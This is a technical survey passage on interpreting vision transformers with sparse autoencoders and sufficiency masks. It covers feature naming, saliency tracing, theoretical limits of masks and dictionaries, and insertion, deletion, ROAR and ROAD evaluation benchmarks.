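Matryoshka SAEs rebuild each activation at several levels of detail. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, rebuild it from the strongest feature alone, then from the strongest 2, 4, 8 and so on, and add up the errors. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests the dictionary itself, so that the first few features must rebuild the activation reasonably well without the later ones. If "red" and "leafy" came first in our dictionary, they would have to rebuild (3, 4) without the combined feature, and "red" would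 be active again. In that paper's toy data, general features in an ordinary SAE were inactive whenever their more specific versions were active, which the nested design is meant to prevent.

On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues left 0.2% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 17% for a TopK SAE with 64 active features. But its dictionary had eight times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and about a quarter of those features were active on an average picture. A full explanation would therefore list about twice as many feature strengths as there were numbers in the original activation. A second version, weighted more heavily toward sparsity, still had more active features than the activation had dimensions.

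Archetypal SAEs limit the directions instead of the strengths. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced them because ordinary SAEs trained twice on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries. Every direction must be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres that stand in for them. For example, if no activation in the data had a negative first number, no direction could have one either. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from this rule, explained 89.3% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, almost the same as a TopK SAE.

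### The CLS token or the patches

In a vision transformer, an SAE can learn from the patch vectors or the CLS vector. Only patch features come with a location, but CLS features in the last layer come from the vector that most classifiers use to compute their scores. Patch features in earlier layers can affect those scores only through the layers that follow.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), an SAE trained on the CLS vector of a vision transformer explained 99.3% of the variance, and one trained on patch vectors explained 94.7%. But even at the layer where the CLS SAEs used the largest share of their features, only 14.1% were ever active. At an early layer, 16 active features were enough to reconstruct the CLS vector almost perfectly, apparently because it held little information yet. A high reconstruction score can therefore mean that the vector held little information to reconstruct.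 The SAE in *CFM* (2026), trained on processed patch vectors from CLIP, explained much less of the variance, about 73%.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026) notes that most of this research is on CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Fel and colleagues also covered DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP), a supervised vision transformer and two convolutional networks. The choice of model affects which features turn up. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on patches from CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP they found a feature for Brazil, active on Rio de Janeiro and the Brazilian flag but not on Machu Picchu, and another for accidents, active on both photographs and cartoons. They found no counterpart to either in DINOv2, but they looked through the features by hand and may have missed some.

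### Five claims in one explanation

Suppose an explanation states that a classifier answered "strawberry" because a "red fruit" feature was active on the left side of the picture. It makes five claims:

- **Reconstruction:** the SAE rebuilds the activation with little left over.
- **Unit:** the feature is something the model has, and not just a convenient way to add up its activations.
- **Name:** "red fruit" describes what the feature responds to.
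- **Location:** the left side of the picture is what made the feature active.
- **Effect:** the feature changed the output.

Each can fail while others hold. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish six levels of claim, from the claim that an activation contains certain information to the claim that an account predicts the results of new interventions. They warn that the levels don't simply imply one another.

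Reconstruction can be poor without affecting a test of what a feature does. Stevens and colleagues test a feature by encoding the activation, changing that feature's strength, decoding the result and adding back the original reconstruction error. Adding the error back is sensible because otherwise the error itself might change the output. But the test then works equally well whether the SAE missed 1% of the activation or 27%, so it shows what one feature does but not how much of the model's information is outside the dictionary.

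The unit claim can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect. In the worked example, "red and leafy" at 5 gives (3, 4), and so does "red" at 3 plus "leafy" at 4. The SAE's penalty favours the single feature, but the classifier might well process red and leafy separately, and the activation (3, 4) can't show whether it does.

### Names from top-activating pictures

In early layers, the pictures that most activate a feature are a poor basis for naming it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recommends looking instead at the patches that most activate it. An early feature is often active on just one or a few patches, so the whole picture gives little clue to its meaning.

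A few matching examples can mislead us about what a feature represents. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2 for a Brazil feature and found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

Top pictures also can't separate properties that usually appear together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe a bird feature whose top pictures suggested pale tail feathers. The pictures could equally have suggested the tail's pose or a bird in flight. They moved the patch activations along the feature's direction and used a separate network to turn the result back into a picture. Raising the feature made the tail white, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

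These edited pictures are useful but indirect evidence about the feature, because the second network has its own errors. Gu and colleagues found that such edits moved the feature itself in the right direction 64.4% of the time for patch features. Naming a feature in words also loses information. Given only a written description of a feature, a language model correctly picked which of two similar pictures activated it more between 59% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

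### Names from steering on a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, name features without using any example pictures. They studied Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two systems in which a vision transformer passes its activations to a language model. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a TopK SAE with 8,192 features on one layer of the vision transformer.
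2. Give the system a plain white image.
3. Add the feature's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activation at every position in that layer.
4. Ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence.

The answer becomes the feature's name. For comparison, the same language model also named each feature from the five pictures that activated it most, with a heatmap showing where the feature was active. A third method combined these pictures with steering.

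To score a name, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and compared how strongly those pictures and random photographs activated the feature. The scores below are the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so a useless name gets about 0.5.

| Source of the name | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
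|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Five top pictures with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gives worse names than top pictures, but combining the two improves the names. The test somewhat favours top pictures because it measures what activates a feature. Steering shows the feature's later effect on the language model, which could differ from what activates it.

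Steering's main advantage is in naming backgrounds. For one feature, the top pictures led to a name about a bird on a branch, while steering led to a name about dense branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well the names matched the active regions. In InternVL3, 125 of these had a background name from steering and an animal name from top pictures with heatmaps. Hiding the inactive patches instead of adding a heatmap cut this to 19, so much of the problem seems to come from how the pictures were presented. The comparison treats the steering name as correct and covers only features picked for large disagreements.

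The language model may make things up. Without steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described the white image as a bird in flight, though two smaller versions correctly described it as blank. As a check, a test on 1,000 features also used random directions of the same length. These produced names that scored 0.439, against 0.691 for real features, so the names do carry information about the feature. However, a feature added everywhere in a white image may have a different effect in an ordinary photograph, which activates many other features.

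Ferrando and colleagues also measured how well the region that a feature's name describes overlaps with the region where the feature is active. Every method scored only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The low scores could come from poor names or from features that are active away from the thing they represent.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

A patch vector starts out describing one small square of the image. Attention then mixes in information from the rest of the image at every layer, so by the last layers the vector can carry information about something on the other side. Highlighting the patches where a feature is active may therefore highlight the wrong part of the image.

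*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) addresses this with a method named CaFE. CaFE treats the feature's strength at one position as the output to explain, and traces it back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's layers to the original patches. It does this with AttnLRP, a rule that divides the strength at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. The result is a saliency map for a feature instead of a class.

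Han and colleagues applied CaFE to a large CLIP model, with a Matryoshka SAE for each layer. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but CaFE's map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They say the feature requires both the pills and a frowning face.

The maps were tested by adding patches from the original image to a blank one, highest-ranked first, and measuring how quickly the feature's strength returned. Patches ranked by CaFE restored it faster than patches ranked by the feature's own activation, across the layers tested. The improvement was modest for features whose location already made sense. AttnLRP traced a feature's strength back to the image better than three other methods, including plain gradients.

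The word "causal" in the title relies on the insertion test, because tracing a feature's strength backwards doesn't change anything in the model. The test shows only that some patches are enough to restore the feature on a blank background. This is the same kind of claim that a sufficiency mask supports, and it also depends on the fill. In a follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) more cautiously describe the test as a proxy for sufficiency and write that the method "generally outperforms" ranking by activation.

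Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by eye for mismatches between where a feature was active and where its cause was. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and all the early cases were features active only on the CLS token. The rate peaked at about 14% in layer 22, so even late in this model, most features were active roughly where their cause was. The exceptions tended to be abstract, such as a feature for "three" that was active on three round objects, on two dogs with a person, and on a ball with the digit 3. A heatmap of activity is a poor guide to what such features mean. CLS features have no such heatmap, and Kim and colleagues argue that tracing back to the pixels is the only way to see what in the picture supports them.

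### From a feature to an output

The usual estimate of how much a feature contributes to an output multiplies its strength by the gradient along its direction:

contribution of feature k ≈ zₖ × (g · dₖ)

Here zₖ is the feature's strength, dₖ is its direction, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation instead of the pixels. The product estimates how far the output would fall if the feature's strength were set to zero. For patch features, we sum the products over all patches. Gu and colleagues use a version of this to find which patch features support a given CLS feature. They take absolute values so that positive and negative contributions in different places don't cancel.

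Suppose the gradient of the "strawberry" score at the activation (3, 4) is (0.1, −0.05). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so "red and leafy" at 4.8 contributes 0.096, and the reconstruction error contributes another 0.004. The same activation can also be described as "red" at 3, which contributes 0.3, and "leafy" at 4, which contributes −0.2. The total is 0.1 either way, but in the first explanation a single feature has a small positive effect, while in the second leaves count against "strawberry". Both calculations are correct, so which explanation describes the model depends on whether the model's units are the single feature or the pair.

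The estimate also assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as a feature falls to zero. The model with two strawberries breaks this assumption because either strawberry is enough to keep its score high. The gradient for each strawberry's features is about zero, so the formula credits neither strawberry. Setting features to zero, singly and in groups, and rerunning the model avoids the assumption but requires one run for each combination.

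## What theory says about masks and dictionaries

Better searches and more data could fix some of the problems described so far, but others would remain even with a perfect search and unlimited data. Mathematical results help distinguish the two kinds of problem.

### Many sufficient regions and no fast way to the smallest

Suppose a model answers "strawberry" whenever at least 10 of the 20 strawberries in a basket are visible. Any 10 strawberries form a minimal sufficient region, because taking one away changes the answer. There are 184,756 such regions, and a mask shows just one of them. Each strawberry belongs to only half of the regions, so no single strawberry is necessary.

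A minimal region may not be the smallest one, and testing every region isn't feasible. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels usually has 196 patches, which gives about 10⁵⁹ possible regions. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest region under one fixed fill is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed region is quick, but no known method of finding the smallest one stays fast on large inputs, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is even harder with random fills, or with every fill in a range, partly because checking even one region can be hard.

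Finding a region close to the smallest size is also hard. In a picture with n pixels, the whole picture is at most n times the size of the smallest region. Bassan and colleagues proved that, for fixed or random fills, guaranteeing even a slightly better factor, such as n^0.99, is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, so they don't limit how fast a heuristic search runs on ordinary photographs, but they affect what we can conclude from a mask's size. If a mask covers 2% of the picture and preserves the class, the smallest sufficient region with the same fill covers 2% or less. If the search returns a 4% mask for another model, that model may need more of the picture, or the search may have done worse on it.

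### Masks that support wrong answers

A search that finds a mask for the right answer may also find one for a wrong answer. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) showed this in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* with two CIFAR-10 pictures, a ship and a bird. The network assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to each correct class, and at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship and to "frog" for the bird. The researchers then searched for masks supporting those two wrong classes. To score a mask, they revealed the pixels on a grey background in order of their mask values and averaged the class probability over all the steps. The average was about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog".

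This can happen in two ways. First, the picture may contain some real evidence for the wrong class. Suppose four parts of a picture contribute +3, +2, −1 and −1 to a score, and the model answers "ship" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The total is +3, so the answer is "ship", but keeping only the last two parts gives −2, so the answer becomes "cat". The model does count those parts towards "cat", but the others outweigh them.

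The mask can also create evidence, like the artefacts Fong and Vedaldi found. The shape of the grey area may raise the score for "frog" even if the visible pixels would not raise it in their original surroundings.

A successful mask is therefore weak evidence about why the model gave its answer, unless the same search fails for wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic for this. A mask method is complete if it can support the answers that the model gives, and sound if it cannot support answers that the model doesn't give. Let f be the probability of a class on the whole picture, and g the average probability with the mask made for that class:

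completeness = g ÷ f, or 1 if that is larger than 1

soundness = f ÷ g, or 1 if that is larger than 1

They compute both for every class and take the worst value, with small floors so that negligible probabilities don't dominate.

For one picture, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Masks made with a weak penalty on ragged edges gave average probabilities of 0.70 and 0.29, while masks made with a stronger penalty gave 0.65 and 0.15. The weak penalty would score better on a test of the top class alone, but its soundness is only about 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the stronger one. Over 1,000 pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, increasing this penalty tenfold raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84.

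Gupta and colleagues also proved that a similar restriction helps in a linear model. They shuffle the inputs and allow only masks that are unbroken blocks of a certain length. With high probability, some block supports the right answer and no block supports the wrong one. A long block is like a random sample of the inputs, so its total usually has the same sign as the total of all the inputs. An unrestricted mask can support the wrong answer by selecting only the negative inputs, and requiring a very short block does little to prevent this. This suggests that masks covering 1 or 2% of a picture are especially suspect, though the theorem covers only linear models.

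The random crops, rotations and fills in SEAMS should make it harder for a mask's outline to supply evidence. Checking whether they are enough would require running SEAMS for classes that the model considers very unlikely. The separate masks for "ice cream" and "chocolate sauce" on the sundae don't test this, because the model gave both classes a high probability.

A method can also score high on soundness because it doesn't produce masks meant to support wrong answers. Phang and colleagues' method returns the same mask for every class and scored 0.84 on soundness. Random maps scored 0.69, while Fong and Vedaldi's masks scored 0.60.

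A sufficiency claim can be true even when soundness is low. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, a model might give "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and a mask that keeps only the cat might raise "cat" to 0.95. Soundness is then about 0.2, but the cat's region is still enough for "cat". It would be wrong, however, to present that region as the reason for the model's answer to the whole picture.

### Whether the impossibility theorems apply to masks

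Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular explanation methods can be no better than guessing at questions such as whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. Their theorems cover methods that give each input a number and meet two conditions:

- Complete: the numbers add up to the output on the picture minus the average output on a baseline, such as a black picture. This is unrelated to completeness in Gupta and colleagues' sense.
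- Linear: if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's number depends only on its own function.

Shapley values meet both conditions, as do integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from the baseline to the picture.

The theorems also assume that the baseline includes values outside the small range that the question is about. Finally, they assume that the models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and be piecewise linear outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

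Suppose the only input is the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.6 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and the model outputs 0.9 for the picture and 0.1 for the baseline. By completeness, the watermark's number must be 0.8, the difference between the outputs. But the output could be flat, rising or falling between brightness 0.5 and 0.7, and the number would still be 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any number is compatible with any behaviour inside such a range, because changes outside it can compensate. A test based only on the number therefore has, in the worst case, a false alarm rate at least as high as its detection rate.

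Trained networks need not be worst cases, so the researchers also tested the methods on trained networks. On three datasets of small images, Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing when used to predict the effect of changing a single pixel. So did plain gradients and LIME, which the theorems don't cover.

Sufficiency masks meet neither condition. Suppose two parts of a picture add 0.5 and 0.3 to a score that starts at 0, and a mask must preserve at least 60% of the total. The first part is enough, so the mask values are 1 and 0. They add up to 1 instead of 0.8, so the mask isn't complete. It isn't linear either, because if the model used only the second part, that part's mask value would change from 0 to 1 even though it still added 0.3 to the score.

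The theorems therefore don't apply to sufficiency masks, but this doesn't make masks reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues list several mask methods that have done better in experiments, including Fong and Vedaldi's, and note that nobody has established mathematically when such methods work. Two models can give the same outputs on every composite that a search tries but respond differently to a slightly brighter watermark, so a mask can't show how a model would respond to that change. It is safer to claim only that a region was enough with a particular fill, because running the model on that composite tests the claim directly.

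Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test for other questions too. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in 10 pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. That number of runs is not out of proportion to the 8,000 composites SEAMS uses to make one mask.

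*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for methods that score inputs one by one, which holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups. This favours explanations based on regions, as does the earlier example of the two strawberries, where no pair of numbers could predict the effect of every removal.

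Anchors resemble sufficiency masks more closely. An anchor is a rule, such as "this input variable is above 0.3", plus the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the input being explained. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the models compatible with it are less able to fit random labels than the models compatible with the prediction alone. For decision trees of unlimited depth, a rule that holds 95% of the time isn't informative, because the exceptions can fall anywhere among the inputs that satisfy the rule. A rule that always holds is informative if it covers a set of inputs with positive probability.

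A sufficiency mask usually doesn't meet that standard. It fixes the visible pixels at exact values, and if pixel values are continuous, the chance of getting exactly those values again is zero. Even a mask that works with every possible fill would meet the standard only if it also worked when the visible pixels changed slightly.

### When sparse coding recovers the true directions

The theory of dictionaries is more encouraging, provided that every activation is a sum of at most k directions from a fixed set. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that the data then determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features, under two conditions. First, no activation can be described in two different ways using at most k features. Second, the data must contain enough examples of each combination of k features.

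When each activation has only one active feature, it lies along one of the true directions, so any other dictionary that rebuilds the data with one feature at a time needs a direction along each of those lines. If it has no more features than the true dictionary, the two must match. When two features can be active, the earlier dictionary of "red", "leafy" and "red and leafy" breaks the first condition, because it describes the activation (3, 4) in two ways.

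*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data and relaxes the second condition, requiring only that the combinations containing a given feature have only that feature in common. But the guarantee weakens when the learned dictionary is too large. If there are 100 true features, each occurring in five combinations, a learned dictionary of 110 features is only guaranteed to contain 60 of them.

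The theorem's general formula also requires more than 10¹⁰⁰ activations for 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. That amount is sufficient, but much less may be enough, so the formula doesn't show that SAEs of this size fail, only that the theorem can't guarantee they work.

SAE training may also miss a solution even when the data determine it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that almost never occur together. One SAE unit responds to both and rebuilds each as (0.5, 0.5), while a second unit stays inactive. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it, so training can get stuck there. They also show an SAE that has almost no error even though none of its directions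 match the true ones.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder fully recovers the true features when they are so rare that almost every input has only one. The proof also requires a large enough dictionary and true feature directions that never point partly the same way. A single patch might come close to having only one feature, but the CLS vector of a street scene probably has several.

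*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two SAEs trained on the same data will have nearly the same dictionary and feature strengths. Both SAEs must reconstruct the activations almost exactly, and the features active on any two inputs, taken together, must be close to perpendicular to each other. The features must also occur in varied combinations and strengths, and no two may always occur together.

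This guarantees agreement between runs, but two runs could agree on the wrong directions. Nelson and colleagues also proved that, for some stable dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well while activating different features on the same inputs.

### Concepts that don't lie along a direction

All these guarantees assume that concepts are directions. Suppose instead that a model stores the angle of an edge as a point on a circle, with all angles equally common. An SAE with eight evenly spaced directions and one active feature per input then explains about 95% of the variance. If we rotate all eight directions by 10 degrees, it explains exactly the same amount. People could give either set of features sensible names, such as "edge at about 45 degrees", but the boundaries between the features would come from the SAE. Adding more features would reduce the error, but there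 would still be no single correct set.

Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as covering such curved shapes with flat pieces. Their guarantee can still apply to the pieces, but it requires nearly exact reconstruction, which eight features don't achieve on a circle.

SAEs have a different problem with concepts stored as closeness to a central point, which is how DINOv2 appears to store handwritten digits. An SAE feature gets stronger the further an activation extends along its direction, but an activation that extends too far no longer represents the digit. Chiaburu and colleagues also point to work on concepts that interact with each other or need several dimensions.

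### Two dictionaries for one activation

Even when every concept is a direction, SAE training can favor the wrong dictionary. Suppose the first number in an activation represents red, the second represents leaves, and the output is the first number. For a picture with both, the activation is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

One dictionary has the directions e₁ = (1, 0) for "red" and e₂ = (0, 1) for "leafy", and rebuilds the activation with a strength of 1 for each. The other has a merged direction, (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and a difference direction, (e₂ − e₁)/√2. It rebuilds the activation equally well with a strength of √2 for the merged feature and 0 for the difference feature. The table shows what each feature contributes to the output.

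| Picture | Activation | Red | Leafy | Merged | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and leaves | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the two cues always occur together in training, sparsity favours the merged dictionary because it needs one active feature instead of two, and a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2. The resulting explanation attributes the whole output to "red and leafy", although the model ignores leaves. Setting the merged feature to zero on these pictures lowers the output from 1 to 0, which seems to confirm the explanation.

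In a picture with leaves alone, the merged feature is still active, with a strength of 0.71, and contributes 0.5. The difference feature contributes −0.5 and cancels it. But if an SAE is trained only on pictures with both cues, learning the difference feature would not reduce its training loss, because that feature would never be active. The −0.5 then ends up in the reconstruction error, and a list of active features shows only the misleading 0.5.

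Merging can lower the penalty even if the cues don't always occur together. Suppose a share p of pictures has both cues, the rest have only one, and strengths may be negative. The average sum of absolute strengths is 1 + p with the separate dictionary and 1.41 with the merged one, so the merged dictionary has the lower penalty once more than about 41% of pictures contain both cues. A larger dictionary could hold both the merged and the separate features, but would then be prone to absorption.

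With these dictionaries, as with the two strawberries, several descriptions fit equally well. The method picks the one with the fewest pixels or the least total strength, whether or not the model works that way. To choose on better grounds, we need inputs on which the descriptions disagree, such as a picture with leaves and nothing red.

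## Tests that remove or keep parts of the image

Altered images can help to choose between two explanations that fit a model equally well on whole images. The simplest alteration is to hide part of the image. If a saliency map ranks the pixels correctly, hiding the top-ranked pixels should lower the class probability quickly, and showing only those pixels should keep it high.

### Insertion and deletion

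The deletion test turns the first prediction into a score:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by the saliency map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a fill, such as grey.
3. Run the model and record the probability of the class it chose on the whole picture.
4. Replace the next few percent, and continue until only the fill is left.
5. Average the recorded probabilities. A low average is good.

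The insertion test starts with only the fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher average is better. Deletion extends the comprehensiveness score from one region to a whole ranking, and insertion does the same for sufficiency.

The model from the earlier example gives "strawberry" 0.9 if at least one strawberry is visible and 0.1 otherwise. We can divide the picture into four parts: the left strawberry, the right strawberry, the leaves and the background. Map A ranks the left strawberry first and the right one last, as a sufficiency mask might. Map B ranks the two strawberries first and second.

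| Parts restored or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

The two maps score the same on insertion, but map B scores much better on deletion. A method that stops after finding one strawberry will therefore tend to do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

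Researchers also call deletion "most relevant first" to distinguish it from the opposite order, which removes the least relevant pixels first. In that order, a good map should keep the probability high for as long as possible. This test is insertion run backwards, because removing the lowest-ranked 90% of pixels leaves the top 10% on the fill, the same picture that insertion produces after adding the top 10%. Good results on both tests therefore count as one piece of evidence. The name "deletion" can mislead, since the main "pixel deletion" benchmark of Trędowicz and colleagues removes the least relevant pixels first, so a high score is good.

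Some papers subtract the most-relevant-first score from the least-relevant-first score, which can hide a disagreement between the two scores. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) compared its method, BiCAM, with an older one, AGCAM, by setting ImageNet patches to zero one at a time. BiCAM did better when the least relevant patches were removed first (0.548 against 0.530), but AGCAM did slightly better when the most relevant were removed first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better). BiCAM has the better difference, 0.382 to 0.369.

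### Retraining and estimated fills

In these tests, the probability may fall only because the altered pictures are out of distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining to rule this out, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has these steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
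2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat for other shares, other methods and a random ranking.

The new network was trained on images with filled-in areas, so these areas are no longer unlike its training data. If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels probably carried information about the class. But if we hide the left strawberry in every picture, a new network can learn to use the right one. Its accuracy may then not fall at all, even if the old network relied on the left strawberry.

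The shape of the hidden area can also reveal the class, and retraining makes this problem worse. If a method always hides the whole strawberry, a network retrained on these images can learn that a strawberry-shaped hole means "strawberry". Its accuracy then stays high although the fruit is gone, so a saliency map that found the fruit perfectly gets a bad score.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROAD (remove and debias), a test designed to reduce this leak without retraining. ROAD estimates each removed pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, some of which may also be missing, and adds a little noise. For example, in a row of pixels with the values 2, ?, ?, 8, the missing values are estimated as 4 and 6, so that each is the average of the two beside it. The fill blends into its surroundings, which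 makes the outline of the removed area harder to detect and the image more like those the model was trained on.

ROAD's fill can restore what the test is supposed to remove. Neighbouring pixels give good estimates of missing pixels that are scattered, but only a smooth smear when the missing pixels form one large block. ROAD's results therefore depend on how scattered a map's top pixels are, as well as on whether they are the right ones.

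### How SEAMS does in both orders

Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS against nine other methods using ROAD's fill. Like SEAMS, iGOS++ and extremal perturbations search for a mask. The other seven compute their maps by passing information backwards through the network. The table gives the average class probability on ViT-B/16, in percent.

| Method | Top 10% kept (high is good) | Least relevant removed first (high is good) | Most relevant removed first (low is good) |
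|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 76.6 | 66.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| C-LRP | 30.8 | 71.6 | 23.2 |
| Input × gradient | 27.5 | 79.6 | 55.1 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 23.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.3 | 65.8 | 52.7 |

SEAMS leads by almost 18 points when only the top 10% of pixels remain. It comes second to integrated gradients over the full range of removal when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and fourth when the most relevant are removed first. On a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, it came first, second and third in the same three tests, but C-LRP, one of the methods that beat it in the third test on the first model, doesn't run on that transformer. DAVE and AttnLRP, the runners-up when 10% of pixels remain, come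 last when the most relevant pixels are removed first.

SEAMS's lead also shrinks as more of the image is kept. With 20% kept, SEAMS preserved 80.2% on ViT-B/16 and integrated gradients 75.3%. On DeiT-III-B/16 the gap was 83.2% to 79.0%, which was not statistically significant. With average colour as the fill, SEAMS did best on both the least-relevant-first test (68.1 against 61.9 for DAVE on ViT-B/16) and the insertion test (64.9 against 57.7), but these are nearly the same test. On retinal photographs of premature babies, SEAMS scored 65.9 in the least-relevant-first test and SmoothGrad 62.8, and this difference was not significant either.

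A random control makes the 10% result harder to interpret. On 100 pictures and a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, SEAMS masks preserved a class probability of 58.8%, compared with 51.6% for pixels scattered at random, 28.3% for integrated gradients and 13.5% for a box in the centre of the picture. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that an even scatter is the best case for ROAD, because the fill can interpolate the whole picture from it. So a method can beat integrated gradients on this test without using any information about the model. With 20% kept, SEAMS led the random pixels by more, 81.3% to 66.1%.

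The same experiment included masks that SEAMS had made for a different network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. These preserved 60.3% on ViT-S/16, slightly more than the masks made for ViT-S/16 itself. Trędowicz and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores don't just come from optimising masks against the network that scores them. That seems right, but it also means that a high score isn't evidence that a mask describes a specific network.

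Running SEAMS for longer lowered its score. On the first 100 benchmark pictures, the masks preserved 79.6% after 50 steps and 73.1% after 500. A longer search produces a smaller mask, which gives a less useful ranking of the pixels outside it, and a test that keeps 10% of the picture has to include many of those pixels. The headline score is also for a somewhat different kind of mask from the ones SEAMS normally returns. The benchmark used the median of three 500-step masks for each picture, while the masks of 1 to 2% described earlier came from single searches of 2,000 steps.

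Trędowicz and colleagues also tried changing the highlighted pixels slightly instead of replacing them. An attack that could alter only the top 5% of pixels, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, fooled ViT-B/16 on 85.2% of pictures with SEAMS masks and on 90.1% to 98.8% with five other methods. They interpret the lower rate as a sign that SEAMS selects more stable evidence. It could also mean that SEAMS selects pixels on which the answer depends less, since altering the pixels that matter most should change the answer more easily.

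### Why a method trained for sufficiency wins on sufficiency

SEAMS searches for a mask that keeps the class probability close to its original value while showing as little of the picture as possible. The 10% test measures nearly the same thing, how much of the class probability remains when little of the picture is visible, but it fills the hidden part differently. Most of the other methods estimate something else, such as the effect of a small change to each pixel, so their lower scores are weak evidence of how well they estimate it.

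SEAMS masks also tend to leave out a second strawberry, which then ranks low and keeps the probability high after the first one is removed. This probably explains part of SEAMS's fourth place.

Optimising for sufficiency can't fully explain the better result, though, because extremal perturbations are also optimised to find regions that preserve the score, and they kept only 23.7%. Their masks have to be smooth, so the kept pixels lie close together and ROAD has little to interpolate from.

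*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) presents an extreme case of training for the test: its method, EQO, directly optimises the insertion score, using nested masks of five sizes. On ResNet50, a convolutional network, EQO reached an insertion score of 0.849 on ImageNet, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. Its deletion score was 0.207, the worst of all the methods tested.

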